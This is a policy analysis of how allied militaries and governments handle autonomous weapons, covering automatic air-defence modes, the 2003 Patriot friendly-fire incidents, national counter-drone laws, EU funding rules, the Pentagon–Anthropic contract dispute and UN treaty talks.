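Militaries usually let these weapons fire by themselves because the crew may have too little time to decide. Suppose an anti-ship missile flies at 300 metres a second and a ship's radar detects it at 15 kilometres. The missile will hit in 50 seconds, but the crew has less time than that to respond. If the ship's interceptors average 900 metres a second, the crew must launch one within ten seconds of detection to meet the missile 9 kilometres out. A gun that opens fire at 1.5 kilometres has five seconds to stop the missile. If eight missiles arrive together, the 50 seconds allow only about six for each.

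Other conditions make this an easy case. An object that flies very fast and straight at a warship is almost always a weapon, so a simple target profile works well. The gun covers only a small space around the ship, and the crew is on board to watch it. The missile carries no people. These conditions usually occur together, so allied practice alone cannot show which one persuaded governments to let the gun fire by itself.

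Against drones, the argument that a person has too little time to decide depends mostly on how many come at once. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes five minutes to cover the same 15 kilometres, which is long enough for a person to look at it and decide. If forty arrive in those five minutes, the person has seven and a half seconds for each.

### What the crew sets and what the system does

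Four systems account for much of the allies' experience. Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Japan and South Korea also use. Aegis is the American combat system on many US, Japanese, South Korean, Australian and Norwegian warships. Phalanx, an American gun, and Goalkeeper, its Dutch counterpart, are a ship's last line of defence. The armed forces keep the systems' exact settings secret, but a general outline of them is public.

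| System | What the crew sets beforehand | What it does alone in automatic mode | How the crew can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Areas to defend, identification codes, kinds of target it may attack automatically | Classifies and ranks tracks, assigns launchers, fires | Leave automatic mode, put launchers on standby, or order it to hold fire |
| Aegis | Rules for which tracks it may attack | Matches tracks to the rules and launches | Cancel the engagement, or turn a switch that blocks launches |
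| Phalanx and Goalkeeper | Directions in which the gun may fire, criteria for a threat | Searches, tracks, fires, corrects its aim, looks for the next target | Press hold fire, or leave automatic mode |

Aegis shows how much a person can decide in advance. Published descriptions list four settings. In the lower three, the software does more of the preparation at each level, but a person must still order the launch. In the highest, "Auto-Special", the ship fires at any track that fits the rules the crew has activated. A rule might cover any object that approaches from a certain direction, above a certain speed and below a certain height, and sends no friendly identification signal. The captain can activate a rule for sea-skimming missiles and leave every other kind of target to the crew.

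Patriot has two main engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, it recommends a target and an operator fires. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator intervenes. Crews have generally used automatic mode against ballistic missiles but decided themselves whether to fire at aircraft.

American air-defence doctrine has several orders for stopping, and they differ in what happens to missiles already in flight. After "cease fire", the crew launches nothing more at the target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and it requires the crew to destroy those missiles if it can. If an allied liaison officer calls "cease fire" when missiles are already heading for a friendly aircraft, they may still hit it.

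The guns leave a supervisor hardly any time to intervene. Goalkeeper reportedly needs five and a half seconds to detect and destroy a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. Phalanx fires about 75 rounds a second and empties its magazine in roughly 20 seconds. It does not check for a friendly identification signal, and selects targets by their speed, their heading and whether they could still turn to hit the ship. A supervisor can press the hold-fire button, but the most important decision is to switch the gun to automatic only when no friendly aircraft or ship is in its possible line of fire.

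Crews have got that decision wrong. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* was in automatic mode when it fired at chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse radar, and hit the battleship *Missouri*. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft towing its practice target. Both airmen ejected and survived.

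### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing their crews. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a Royal Air Force inquiry into the first case.

Late on 22 March 2003, two Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, the crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet, killing both men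 aboard.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry found the fault in what surrounded them:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover types from around the world. Criteria based on what Iraq actually had would have been much tighter.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery could send encrypted challenges, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
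- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- Planners had routed returning aircraft without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms.

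The missing codes may have mattered less than the list suggests, because a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode. The inquiry concluded only that their absence made the accident more likely. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, but a crew that believes a missile is about to hit it has good reason to fire immediately.

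The inquiry also lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a cause, but the word there means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. A person launched the missile, so under the American definitions this counts as an operator attacking a target that a machine had mislabelled.

The second shootdown, in April, killed a US Navy pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. The main public source is the summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The summary gives no minute-by-minute sequence. This time the system had classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. According to later accounts, the launchers were in automatic mode and on standby when the false track appeared. An officer ordered them made ready as a precaution, and they fired without a separate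 order to shoot. If those accounts are right, the machine fired by itself, whereas a person had approved the shot in the first case.

In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy battery. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. First, the encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated in a "largely automatic" way, which suits a heavy missile attack but not this war. SpaceNews summarised the American findings as a case of too much autonomy,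 which describes only the third shortfall.

Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, almost certainly destroying all of them, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Two of the eleven objects that Patriot fired at in this account were therefore friendly, although the error rate per sortie would look excellent in most tests. Testers would need about 60,000 representative flights without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that this rate was below one in 20,000.

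The panel recommended repairing the IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more oversight and control. The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, and the head of RAF Strike Command added others. Every crew was to confirm after take-off that its aircraft's IFF answered a challenge, and engineers were to make the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the ministry was carrying these out. The United States and NATO have since replaced the old encrypted IFF with a newer one, and the US Army has developed a network that lets a battery use other units' radars. Public documents are less clear about how far the Army changed Patriot's automatic mode.

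More operator control would probably have helped in April. It is a weaker remedy for the Tornado case, because an operator already controlled that launch and had little information beyond what was on the computer. This fits the survey experiments in which people followed wrong advice from a machine. The crew needed a second source of information, such as a working link to a headquarters that knew where the Tornados were.

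### Who may order fire at a drone in peacetime

An air-defence battery in wartime follows rules of engagement, but shooting at a drone over an airport or a barracks in peacetime is first a matter for domestic law, because the drone may belong to a hobbyist and the shot may bring it down on a street or hit an airliner. Several allies have rewritten these laws since 2025.

On 28 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum requiring officials to treat delay in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). The Pentagon released the memorandum on 2 October. Anyone who refuses a request must send written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the military's counter-drone work. If an official does not act within 30 days, the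 requester notifies the secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

The task force will also keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments for those safety reviews (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance, dated 5 November. The changes described in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) are bureaucratic. The new text drops references to a deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

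The memorandum covers the approval of equipment and does not change the rules on using it. Those rules come from section 130i of title 10 of the US Code and from a policy that Hegseth signed in December 2025. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on that policy from the Department of War (the name the Pentagon now uses), leaves engagement decisions to commanders on the spot. They may act beyond their installation's fence and may treat unauthorised surveillance as a threat. The department "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria".

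Neither text mentions automatic fire, so the general directive on autonomous weapons governs it, and that directive fits the new policy poorly. A supervised gun protecting a staffed base is exempt from senior review only if it is used against a time-critical or saturation attack. One drone photographing a runway is a "threat" under the December policy but hardly an attack of that kind, so a gun that selected the drone and shot it down by itself would probably need the review, while a jammer that stopped it by itself would not.

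Commanders also have less discretion in airspace they share with civil aviation. In November five US departments agreed on a common process for evaluating counter-drone technology so that it does not endanger civil aircraft. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) reports that the agreement builds on work including a safety assessment of the military's high-energy laser.

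**Germany.** The Bundestag changed the air security law on 26 February 2026, with votes from the governing parties and the far-right AfD (Reuters, *Germany expands military powers to fight drones*, 2026). It passed the government's bill without amendment (Bundesrat, *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2026). The Bundesrat, the upper house, let the law through in early March (Stemmler, *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, 2026).

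Until then, soldiers who were helping the police could force an aircraft away or fire warning shots, but could not shoot a drone down. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025) contains the bill and the government's reasoning. A German state must first ask for help. The defence ministry then decides alone, whereas the defence minister previously had to consult the interior minister. The ministry may delegate the decision down the military chain of command, for example to the head of the air force. Soldiers may use weapons or jammers only to prevent an especially serious accident. The government interprets this to mean that the circumstances must suggest someone intends to use the drone against human life or a critical facility, and that force must be the only way to stop it.

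This law covers only help to the police. The government holds that the armed forces may already shoot down a foreign state's military drone as an act of defence and protect their own bases under separate rules. Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) similarly divides responsibility for spy drones, with the army covering military sites and the state police covering civilian ones.

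**Lithuania.** Lithuanian forces could once attack a drone only if it was armed or an imminent danger to something important to the state. Parliament changed this in 2025, with 117 of its 141 members in favour. Sytas, writing for Reuters, reports that the chief of defence may now close part of the airspace and have any drone that breaks the rules there shot down. *Lithuania moves to give military faster authority to neutralize drones* (Gaidys, 2025) describes an earlier draft that gave this power to the defence minister or someone the minister authorised.

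The new Lithuanian test is much easier for a machine to apply than the German one, because a radar and a map can establish that a drone is inside a closed area without permission, whereas the German test requires someone to judge what the drone's operator intends. The Lithuanian law removes one obstacle to automatic fire but doesn't authorise it. Lithuania is under pressure to respond to drone incursions. After two in one week in May 2026, President Gitanas Nausėda said the country was ready to use even expensive missiles, according to LRT's *Lithuania ready to shoot down aircraft violating airspace, says president* (2026).

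**Poland.** In January 2026 President Karol Nawrocki signed a law that widens the powers of the armed forces, border guard and police against threats at sea and in the air (Polskie Radio, *New Polish law expands military powers to secure Baltic Sea*, 2026). Poland at Sea's *Poland’s President Signs “Safe Baltic” Law to Strengthen Maritime Security* describes the law as covering Polish maritime areas and the airspace next to them, so it does not appear to set the rule for drones farther inland, such as over Warsaw. In 2025 the defence ministry also wanted to let Polish forces shoot down Russian drones over Ukraine without prior approval from NATO and the EU, according to NV's *Poland set to let military take down drones over Ukraine independently* (2025). It is unclear what became of that plan.

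Reported drone incidents near British defence sites rose from 126 in 2024 to 266 in 2025. The government has responded with a clause in the Armed Forces Bill, which reached the House of Lords on 23 June 2026. The clause is listed as "Interference with uncrewed devices" in UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). According to the government's summary, *Armed Forces Bill 2026*, it would let defence personnel use "approved" equipment to find and stop drones that people use to commit offences at defence sites, without needing the police to act for them. Much would depend on what the ministry approves, since it could allow a jammer's automatic mode or approve the jammer only without it.

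| Country | Who decides | When force is allowed | Automatic fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The commander on the spot | When the commander judges the drone a threat, including for surveillance | Not mentioned; the general directive on autonomous weapons applies |
| Germany | The defence ministry, which may delegate | As a last resort, against a danger to life or a critical facility | Not mentioned |
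| Lithuania | The chief of defence | When a drone breaks the rules in a closed area | Not mentioned |
| Poland | Depends on the place; the 2026 law concerns the sea and nearby airspace | Against threats to security in that area | No public rule apparent |
| United Kingdom | Authorised defence personnel, under the bill | Against drone-related offences at defence sites | Not mentioned |

None of these measures appears to address automatic fire. Lawmakers debated which official may give an order and how quickly, and probably assumed that a person would then fire the weapon. But a German officer with delegated authority might decide in advance, for a whole evening, that any drone entering the closed airspace above a stadium during a mass attack meets the test, and set a gun to fire at them automatically. The text does not clearly forbid this. A court would have to decide whether a judgment made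 at six o'clock can establish that force was the only means left against a particular drone at nine.

### Agreement in principle, or about empty targets?

Allied governments already let machines choose a target and fire. A government that keeps the Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, in automatic mode cannot consistently hold that a person must approve each attack.

Whether that acceptance extends to targets with people aboard is a harder question. Germany comes closest to making the distinction a legal principle. In 2006 its constitutional court overturned a power to shoot down hijacked airliners, because killing innocent passengers to save others would violate their human dignity. The court found no such violation if the aircraft was unmanned or carried only the attackers. The 2026 law accordingly allows weapons to be used only against unmanned aircraft.

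American policy makes no such distinction. Its exemption for defensive weapons treats crewed aircraft as equipment, and both Patriot and Aegis can engage them automatically. Most other allies that use these systems have published nothing on whether their crews may allow this. Soldiers habitually leave the decision to fire on aircraft to a person, which suggests that they see aircraft as different even where the rules do not require them to. The deaths of 2003 gave them a strong reason to see it that way.

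An unmanned target is not enough, either, for allies to let a weapon fire by itself. A lone drone over a runway carries nobody, yet every peacetime measure that identifies a decision-maker leaves the decision to a person or a ministry. This is weak evidence of a principle, because the drafters may never have considered a gun that fires by itself. But it suggests that allies accept autonomous attack most readily when the target is unmanned and a person has no time to decide.

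An attack on rocket launchers in a forest meets neither condition. The launchers have crews, and if a munition spends forty minutes searching for them, a human has time to approve the strike, provided the munition's radio works. A government that cites Phalanx as a precedent for such a munition leaves out most of what made Phalanx acceptable. An interceptor drone that hunts other drones is closer to Phalanx. Its targets carry nobody and may come in dozens, but it flies away from its crew, and a light aircraft may be flying in the same area.

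## Parliaments, funding rules, suppliers and treaty talks as limits

Limits from outside the armed forces can prevent a military from using a weapon that it owns and its doctrine permits. For example, parliament may not have approved the mission, or the company that supplies the software may forbid that use. Some of these limits would take years to remove, but one person could lift others within hours.

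### The Bundestag and German missions abroad

Germany's parliament controls deployments more tightly than most allied parliaments. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the Bundestag's consent, normally in advance, to send soldiers on armed operations abroad. A 2005 statute sets out the procedure. The government's request must state the mission's purpose, legal basis, area, duration and cost, as well as the maximum number of troops and their capabilities. The Bundestag can approve or reject the request by simple majority but cannot amend it, so members who want a condition have to bargain for it before the government submits the text. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent later.

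The French government must inform parliament within three days of starting an operation, and needs a vote only if the operation lasts more than four months. No law requires the British government to hold a vote.

The German rule has exceptions. In an emergency the government may act first and seek parliament's consent afterwards. German aircraft began evacuating people from Kabul on 16 August 2021, and the Bundestag approved the mission nine days later. In a 2015 case about an evacuation from Libya, the court decided that if an emergency operation ends before parliament can consider it, the government only has to report on it. Consent is also unnecessary where the government does not expect fighting, which is why German troops have been stationed in Lithuania without a mandate.

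A vote on a mission does not necessarily settle how its weapons may select targets. The Bundestag came closest to deciding that when it debated armed drones. Germany began leasing Heron TP drones from Israel in 2018, without weapons. The Social Democrats blocked a plan to arm them in December 2020, but on 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the defence committee agreed to it and the budget committee released the money for missiles. German media reported these main conditions:

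- the drones are there to protect German soldiers and their partners, and may not carry out extrajudicial killings;
- the Bundestag's mandate for a mission must expressly allow armed drones;
- a person must decide on every use of a weapon.

The last condition is stricter than anything in the American directive, but the air force has to change little to meet it, because a Heron TP crew already watches a video feed and fires the missile. A loitering munition that searches for its own targets would lose most of its purpose under the same condition. No public text appears to extend the condition to the munitions that Germany ordered from Helsing and Stark in 2026.

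The Bundestag can also control those munitions through its budget committee. The defence ministry must bring any purchase above €25 million to the committee, which can refuse the money or attach conditions. This works well for a large first order but less well for software, because an update that let a munition choose its own targets might cost far less than €25 million and never reach the committee.

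### Belgium's resolution

In a resolution adopted on 19 July 2018, Belgium's Chamber of Representatives asked the government to ensure that Belgian forces never use "killer robots" in military operations, and to work for an international ban on their production and use. No other European ally's parliament had gone as far.

The resolution, however, is only a request, from a parliament that has since been through two elections. Belgium has banned other weapons by statute, anti-personnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, in both cases before any other country. A Belgian commander who used a cluster bomb would therefore be breaking the law, but the resolution does not create a similar ban on autonomous weapons.

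The resolution has mostly affected diplomacy. In 2025 Belgium was the only NATO member among the co-sponsors of the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the list in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In 2026 it was the only NATO member among seven countries that proposed opening treaty negotiations.

The resolution's effect within Belgium is harder to find. Belgian frigates kept their Goalkeeper guns, which select and fire at incoming missiles by themselves, so the government evidently did not think the resolution covered them. That is a sensible reading of "killer robots", but it leaves open which other weapons fall outside the term. The government could adopt a narrower reading without asking the Chamber.

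### What EU money may not pay for

The European Defence Fund pays companies and research institutes in several countries to develop military technology together. It started with a budget of nearly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Regulation 2021/697, which governs the fund, is the closest thing the European allies have to a binding common rule on autonomous weapons.

Article 10 bars the fund from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" when they carry out "strikes against humans". The fund can still support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

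Under that wording, a project is ineligible for funding only if the weapon is lethal, selects and engages targets by itself, and strikes people. A swarm that hunts armoured vehicles might therefore qualify, and the regulation does not specify whether destroying an occupied tank counts as a strike against humans. The exclusion also applies only if the weapon lacks the "possibility" of meaningful human control. A munition offers that possibility if one of its modes requires an operator's approval, even if its users always choose another mode that does not. The regulation does not define meaningful human control, and the Dutch government believes people can exercise it when planning an attack, before launch.

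The defensive exception is narrower than it may look. Its natural purpose is to let the fund pay for ways to detect and defeat other people's autonomous weapons. A gun that shoots down drones would not need the exception, because it does not strike humans. The exception would matter for a countermeasure that could kill people, such as a weapon that automatically attacked the crew launching a swarm. The European Commission, which runs the fund, would have to decide whether such a weapon is a "countermeasure for defensive purposes".

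The exclusion also applies only to work the fund pays for. France could use its own money to develop a weapon that the fund would refuse to support.

Newer EU funds differ on whether they keep the exclusion. The European Defence Industry Programme, which the EU adopted in December 2025 with €1.5 billion, appears to keep it. Security Action for Europe, or SAFE, does not appear to. SAFE offers governments up to €150 billion in loans to buy equipment, and its eligible products include drones and military AI. How the EU passed these laws may help explain the difference. The European Parliament, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, negotiated the Defence Fund's rules jointly with the member states. The member states adopted SAFE alone, under an emergency procedure that gave Parliament no vote, and Parliament went to court over it.

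Changing the 2021 regulation would normally take more than a year, because the Commission has to propose an amendment and both Parliament and the member states have to agree. But the exclusion can end without an amendment, because the fund's budget runs out at the end of 2027. The exclusion will continue after that only if the negotiators write it into whatever replaces the fund.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

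Suppliers can also set limits through their terms of sale. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the AI company Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and staff could use the company's model, Claude, on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", which excluded both restrictions.

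On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If the company refused, the department would cancel the contract. The department also threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

Amodei refused, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable. The Pentagon replied that it had no wish to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that a company should not be able to decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

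The two sides therefore disagreed less about the weapons than about who should have the final say. The Pentagon's position is stronger than its critics acknowledged, because an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it uses force, while a company answers mainly to its owners. A commander also cannot plan an operation around terms that a supplier might reinterpret during it. But "any lawful use" includes fully autonomous weapons, which American law does not forbid and Directive 3000.09 allows after senior review, so the Pentagon was asking for permission to do something it said it did not want to do.

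On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case, which left the company shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

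The department did not have to wait for a court ruling before finding another supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. The published part of the contract permits use for all lawful purposes but bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause forbids little, because department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a person to control each attack. OpenAI's decision to provide its models only through the cloud is a firmer restriction, because a drone that has lost its link cannot use a model in a data centre.

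A supplier's terms are therefore a weak limit when a rival sells a similar product. They did cause a delay, because replacing software takes longer than signing a contract. American forces reportedly kept using Claude in the war against Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. Suppliers can also drop their own restrictions without anyone's consent, as Google did in February 2025 when it abandoned its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons.

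Unclear vocabulary also hampered the dispute. The Pentagon's directive has no category called "fully autonomous weapons". The phrase could cover any weapon that selects and engages targets, including a Patriot battery in automatic mode, or only weapons that nobody supervises. Just Security argues that without clearer definitions companies cannot understand the consequences of the positions they take. A defence ministry that signs the contract has the same problem.

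### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons every autumn, first in its disarmament committee (the First Committee) and then in full session. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show which governments are willing to publicly support new rules.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
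| First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

More states attend the full session, so the committee's totals are best compared with each other. Support in the committee has barely changed. It was 164 states in 2023 and, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 in the latest vote, in autumn 2026.

No ally opposed the 2023 United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, and Turkey was the only NATO member to abstain, according to the UN voting record. That text was easy to support because it mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The 2024 resolution created a new forum for discussing the weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The 2025 resolution called on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons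 to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, reportedly joined Russia in opposing the 2025 one.

The United States also changed its position on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, in November 2025 the United States and Russia opposed a broader UN resolution on military AI that 166 states supported in committee. They also opposed one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

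A vote against a resolution can be a poor guide to a government's policy. The nuclear resolution, which demanded that humans keep control and oversight, passed by 118 to 9, with Britain, France, the United States and Russia voting against it, according to the United Nations. Yet in 2022 the British, French and American governments had promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They evidently objected to something else, perhaps to letting the Assembly make demands about their nuclear forces. A government that votes against a resolution on autonomous weapons may likewise accept most of its content but dislike the forum or the prospect of a treaty.

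### Binding or voluntary rules

Belgium went into the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva wanting it to start negotiations on a binding protocol, an addition to the convention like the one that already covers mines. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama shared this aim. JURIST reports a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, so the total includes governments that had not committed to supporting one.

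The United States wanted voluntary norms and proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The British government had already told the House of Lords that it feared a treaty ban based on a definition of autonomous weapons. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway proposed a middle course, with two tiers that would outlaw some weapons and regulate the rest. This implies firmer rules than Washington wants, though a state can endorse two tiers without promising to put them in a treaty. The Dutch have also helped to run the process. Their foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the September agreement on the experts' text, the news agency AFP reported.

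Supporters of voluntary norms can argue that a treaty without the main military powers would mostly restrain the countries that need it least. Norms can also change as quickly as the technology. The United States got several dozen states to endorse its 2023 declaration on military AI within a year, faster than any treaty could have achieved. Supporters of a treaty reply that a voluntary norm is weakest in a war, when a government most wants to ignore it. Treaties, they add, can also influence states that never join. The United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty but for years limited its use of anti-personnel mines, although it has since loosened that policy more than once.

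The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could block the result. The conference ended early on 21 November after a night of negotiation. Governments gave the experts' group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, but postponed deciding whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swiss news report that names the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a ban. Activists put most of the blame for years of obstruction on Russia, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

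Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair. The group must now draft an instrument rather than just discuss one, and it has two years instead of the five that Washington proposed. But the question that divided the allies remains unresolved, and in 2028 any one government will again be able to block a binding answer.

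Even if talks succeeded quickly, a new protocol would take a long time to bind any state. It enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it. If governments adopted one at the end of 2028 and twenty consented at once, it would take effect in mid-2029. The convention's last protocol, on explosive remnants of war, was adopted in 2003 and took effect three years later. A group of states could instead negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as the founders of the mine and cluster munitions treaties did. They could do this without American or Russian consent, though the United States and Russia would probably not sign the treaty.

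### The Trump–Xi understanding

While the Geneva conference was in session, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reportedly reached a separate understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans. The main account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on television on 20 November (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

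Bessent gave two descriptions of the understanding that differ in scope. In one, humans should "always be involved" in any military decision that AI makes, which could cover a single drone's choice between two lorries. In the other, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major operation should begin without a human being involved. This version would hardly affect autonomous weapons, because a person could meet the requirement by ordering an offensive and releasing a thousand drones that pick their own targets.

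The second version is easier to reconcile with American policy. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding does not appear to have produced a joint text or a way to check compliance, so an allied planner would be unwise to rely on it. It may still have some diplomatic value. If both governments repeat the principle, American delegates will find it harder to argue in Geneva that a rule requiring human involvement would only help China.

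### Who can lift each limit

| Limit | Who can lift it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Bundestag consent to armed missions abroad | Two-thirds of both German chambers, by amending the constitution; or the Constitutional Court, by changing its interpretation | Probably months or years, though in an emergency the government may act before the vote |
| German conditions on armed drones | The government and its majority in the Bundestag | Days or weeks |
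| Belgium's 2018 resolution | The Belgian government, by disregarding it; the Chamber, by replacing it | At once |
| European Defence Fund exclusion | Parliament and the member states, on a Commission proposal | Usually more than a year; it may lapse after 2027 |
| A supplier's terms | The supplier, or the buyer by going elsewhere | Hours to sign with a rival, months to replace the software |
| A future UN protocol | Each state, by not joining or by leaving | A year's notice to leave, and longer for a state that is at war |
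| The Trump–Xi understanding | Either president | At once |

If Russia attacked Lithuania and Germany wanted to let its loitering munitions there choose their own targets, the government could order its brigade to fight and ask the Bundestag for consent afterwards. The coalition could drop the 2022 drone conditions in the same week, if they applied at all. The EU exclusion would not apply to munitions Germany had bought with its own money.

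The supplier might be a harder limit to overcome. If the munitions needed new software to search by themselves, the manufacturer might be the only company able to provide it, since no rival could rewrite its code in a few days. A German manufacturer would very likely agree to provide it, and may have built the function in already. But the defence ministry would be in a better position if it had settled this in the purchase contract.

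## What happens when allies with different rules fight together

Allies who fight together agree on common orders for the operation, but each government keeps its own forces within its own law and policy. *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, a 2020 essay by Hill, a former NATO legal adviser, calls this "legal interoperability". NATO expects each member to act lawfully under the rules that bind it, but does not require all members to follow a single body of law.

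The arrangement was designed for weapons that people fire. It depends on someone from each country having time to notice when the common orders conflict with that country's rules.

### Common rules, caveats and red cards

In a NATO operation, the military commander proposes rules of engagement, drawing on an alliance catalogue called MC 362/1. The members' military representatives review the proposal. The North Atlantic Council then approves it by consensus, so any member government can keep a permission out of the common rules. The commander passes the approved rules to the units and can ask for more if the fighting changes. It is not publicly known whether the catalogue has an entry for autonomous weapons.

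Members do not have to use every permission that has been approved. When a government places troops under a NATO commander, it lists its national caveats, which restrict what those troops may do or where they may go. In Afghanistan, Germany kept most of its soldiers in the north. In 2006, NATO struggled to find reinforcements for heavy fighting in the south. Later that year, at a summit in Riga, the allies agreed that forces could cross such boundaries to help in an emergency.

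The last check is a national officer at the coalition's headquarters who can refuse a particular task, which soldiers call playing the "red card". *Reflections on Operation Unified Protector* (Phinney, 2014) describes how this worked in NATO's air campaign over Libya in 2011. Twelve members supplied aircraft, and the council allowed no civilian casualties. The air component brought the red card holders into its target planning early. By the time the overall commander approved a target, the country whose aircraft would strike it had usually raised any objections. When a target appeared at short notice, a red card holder, the duty officers and a legal adviser assessed it quickly together.

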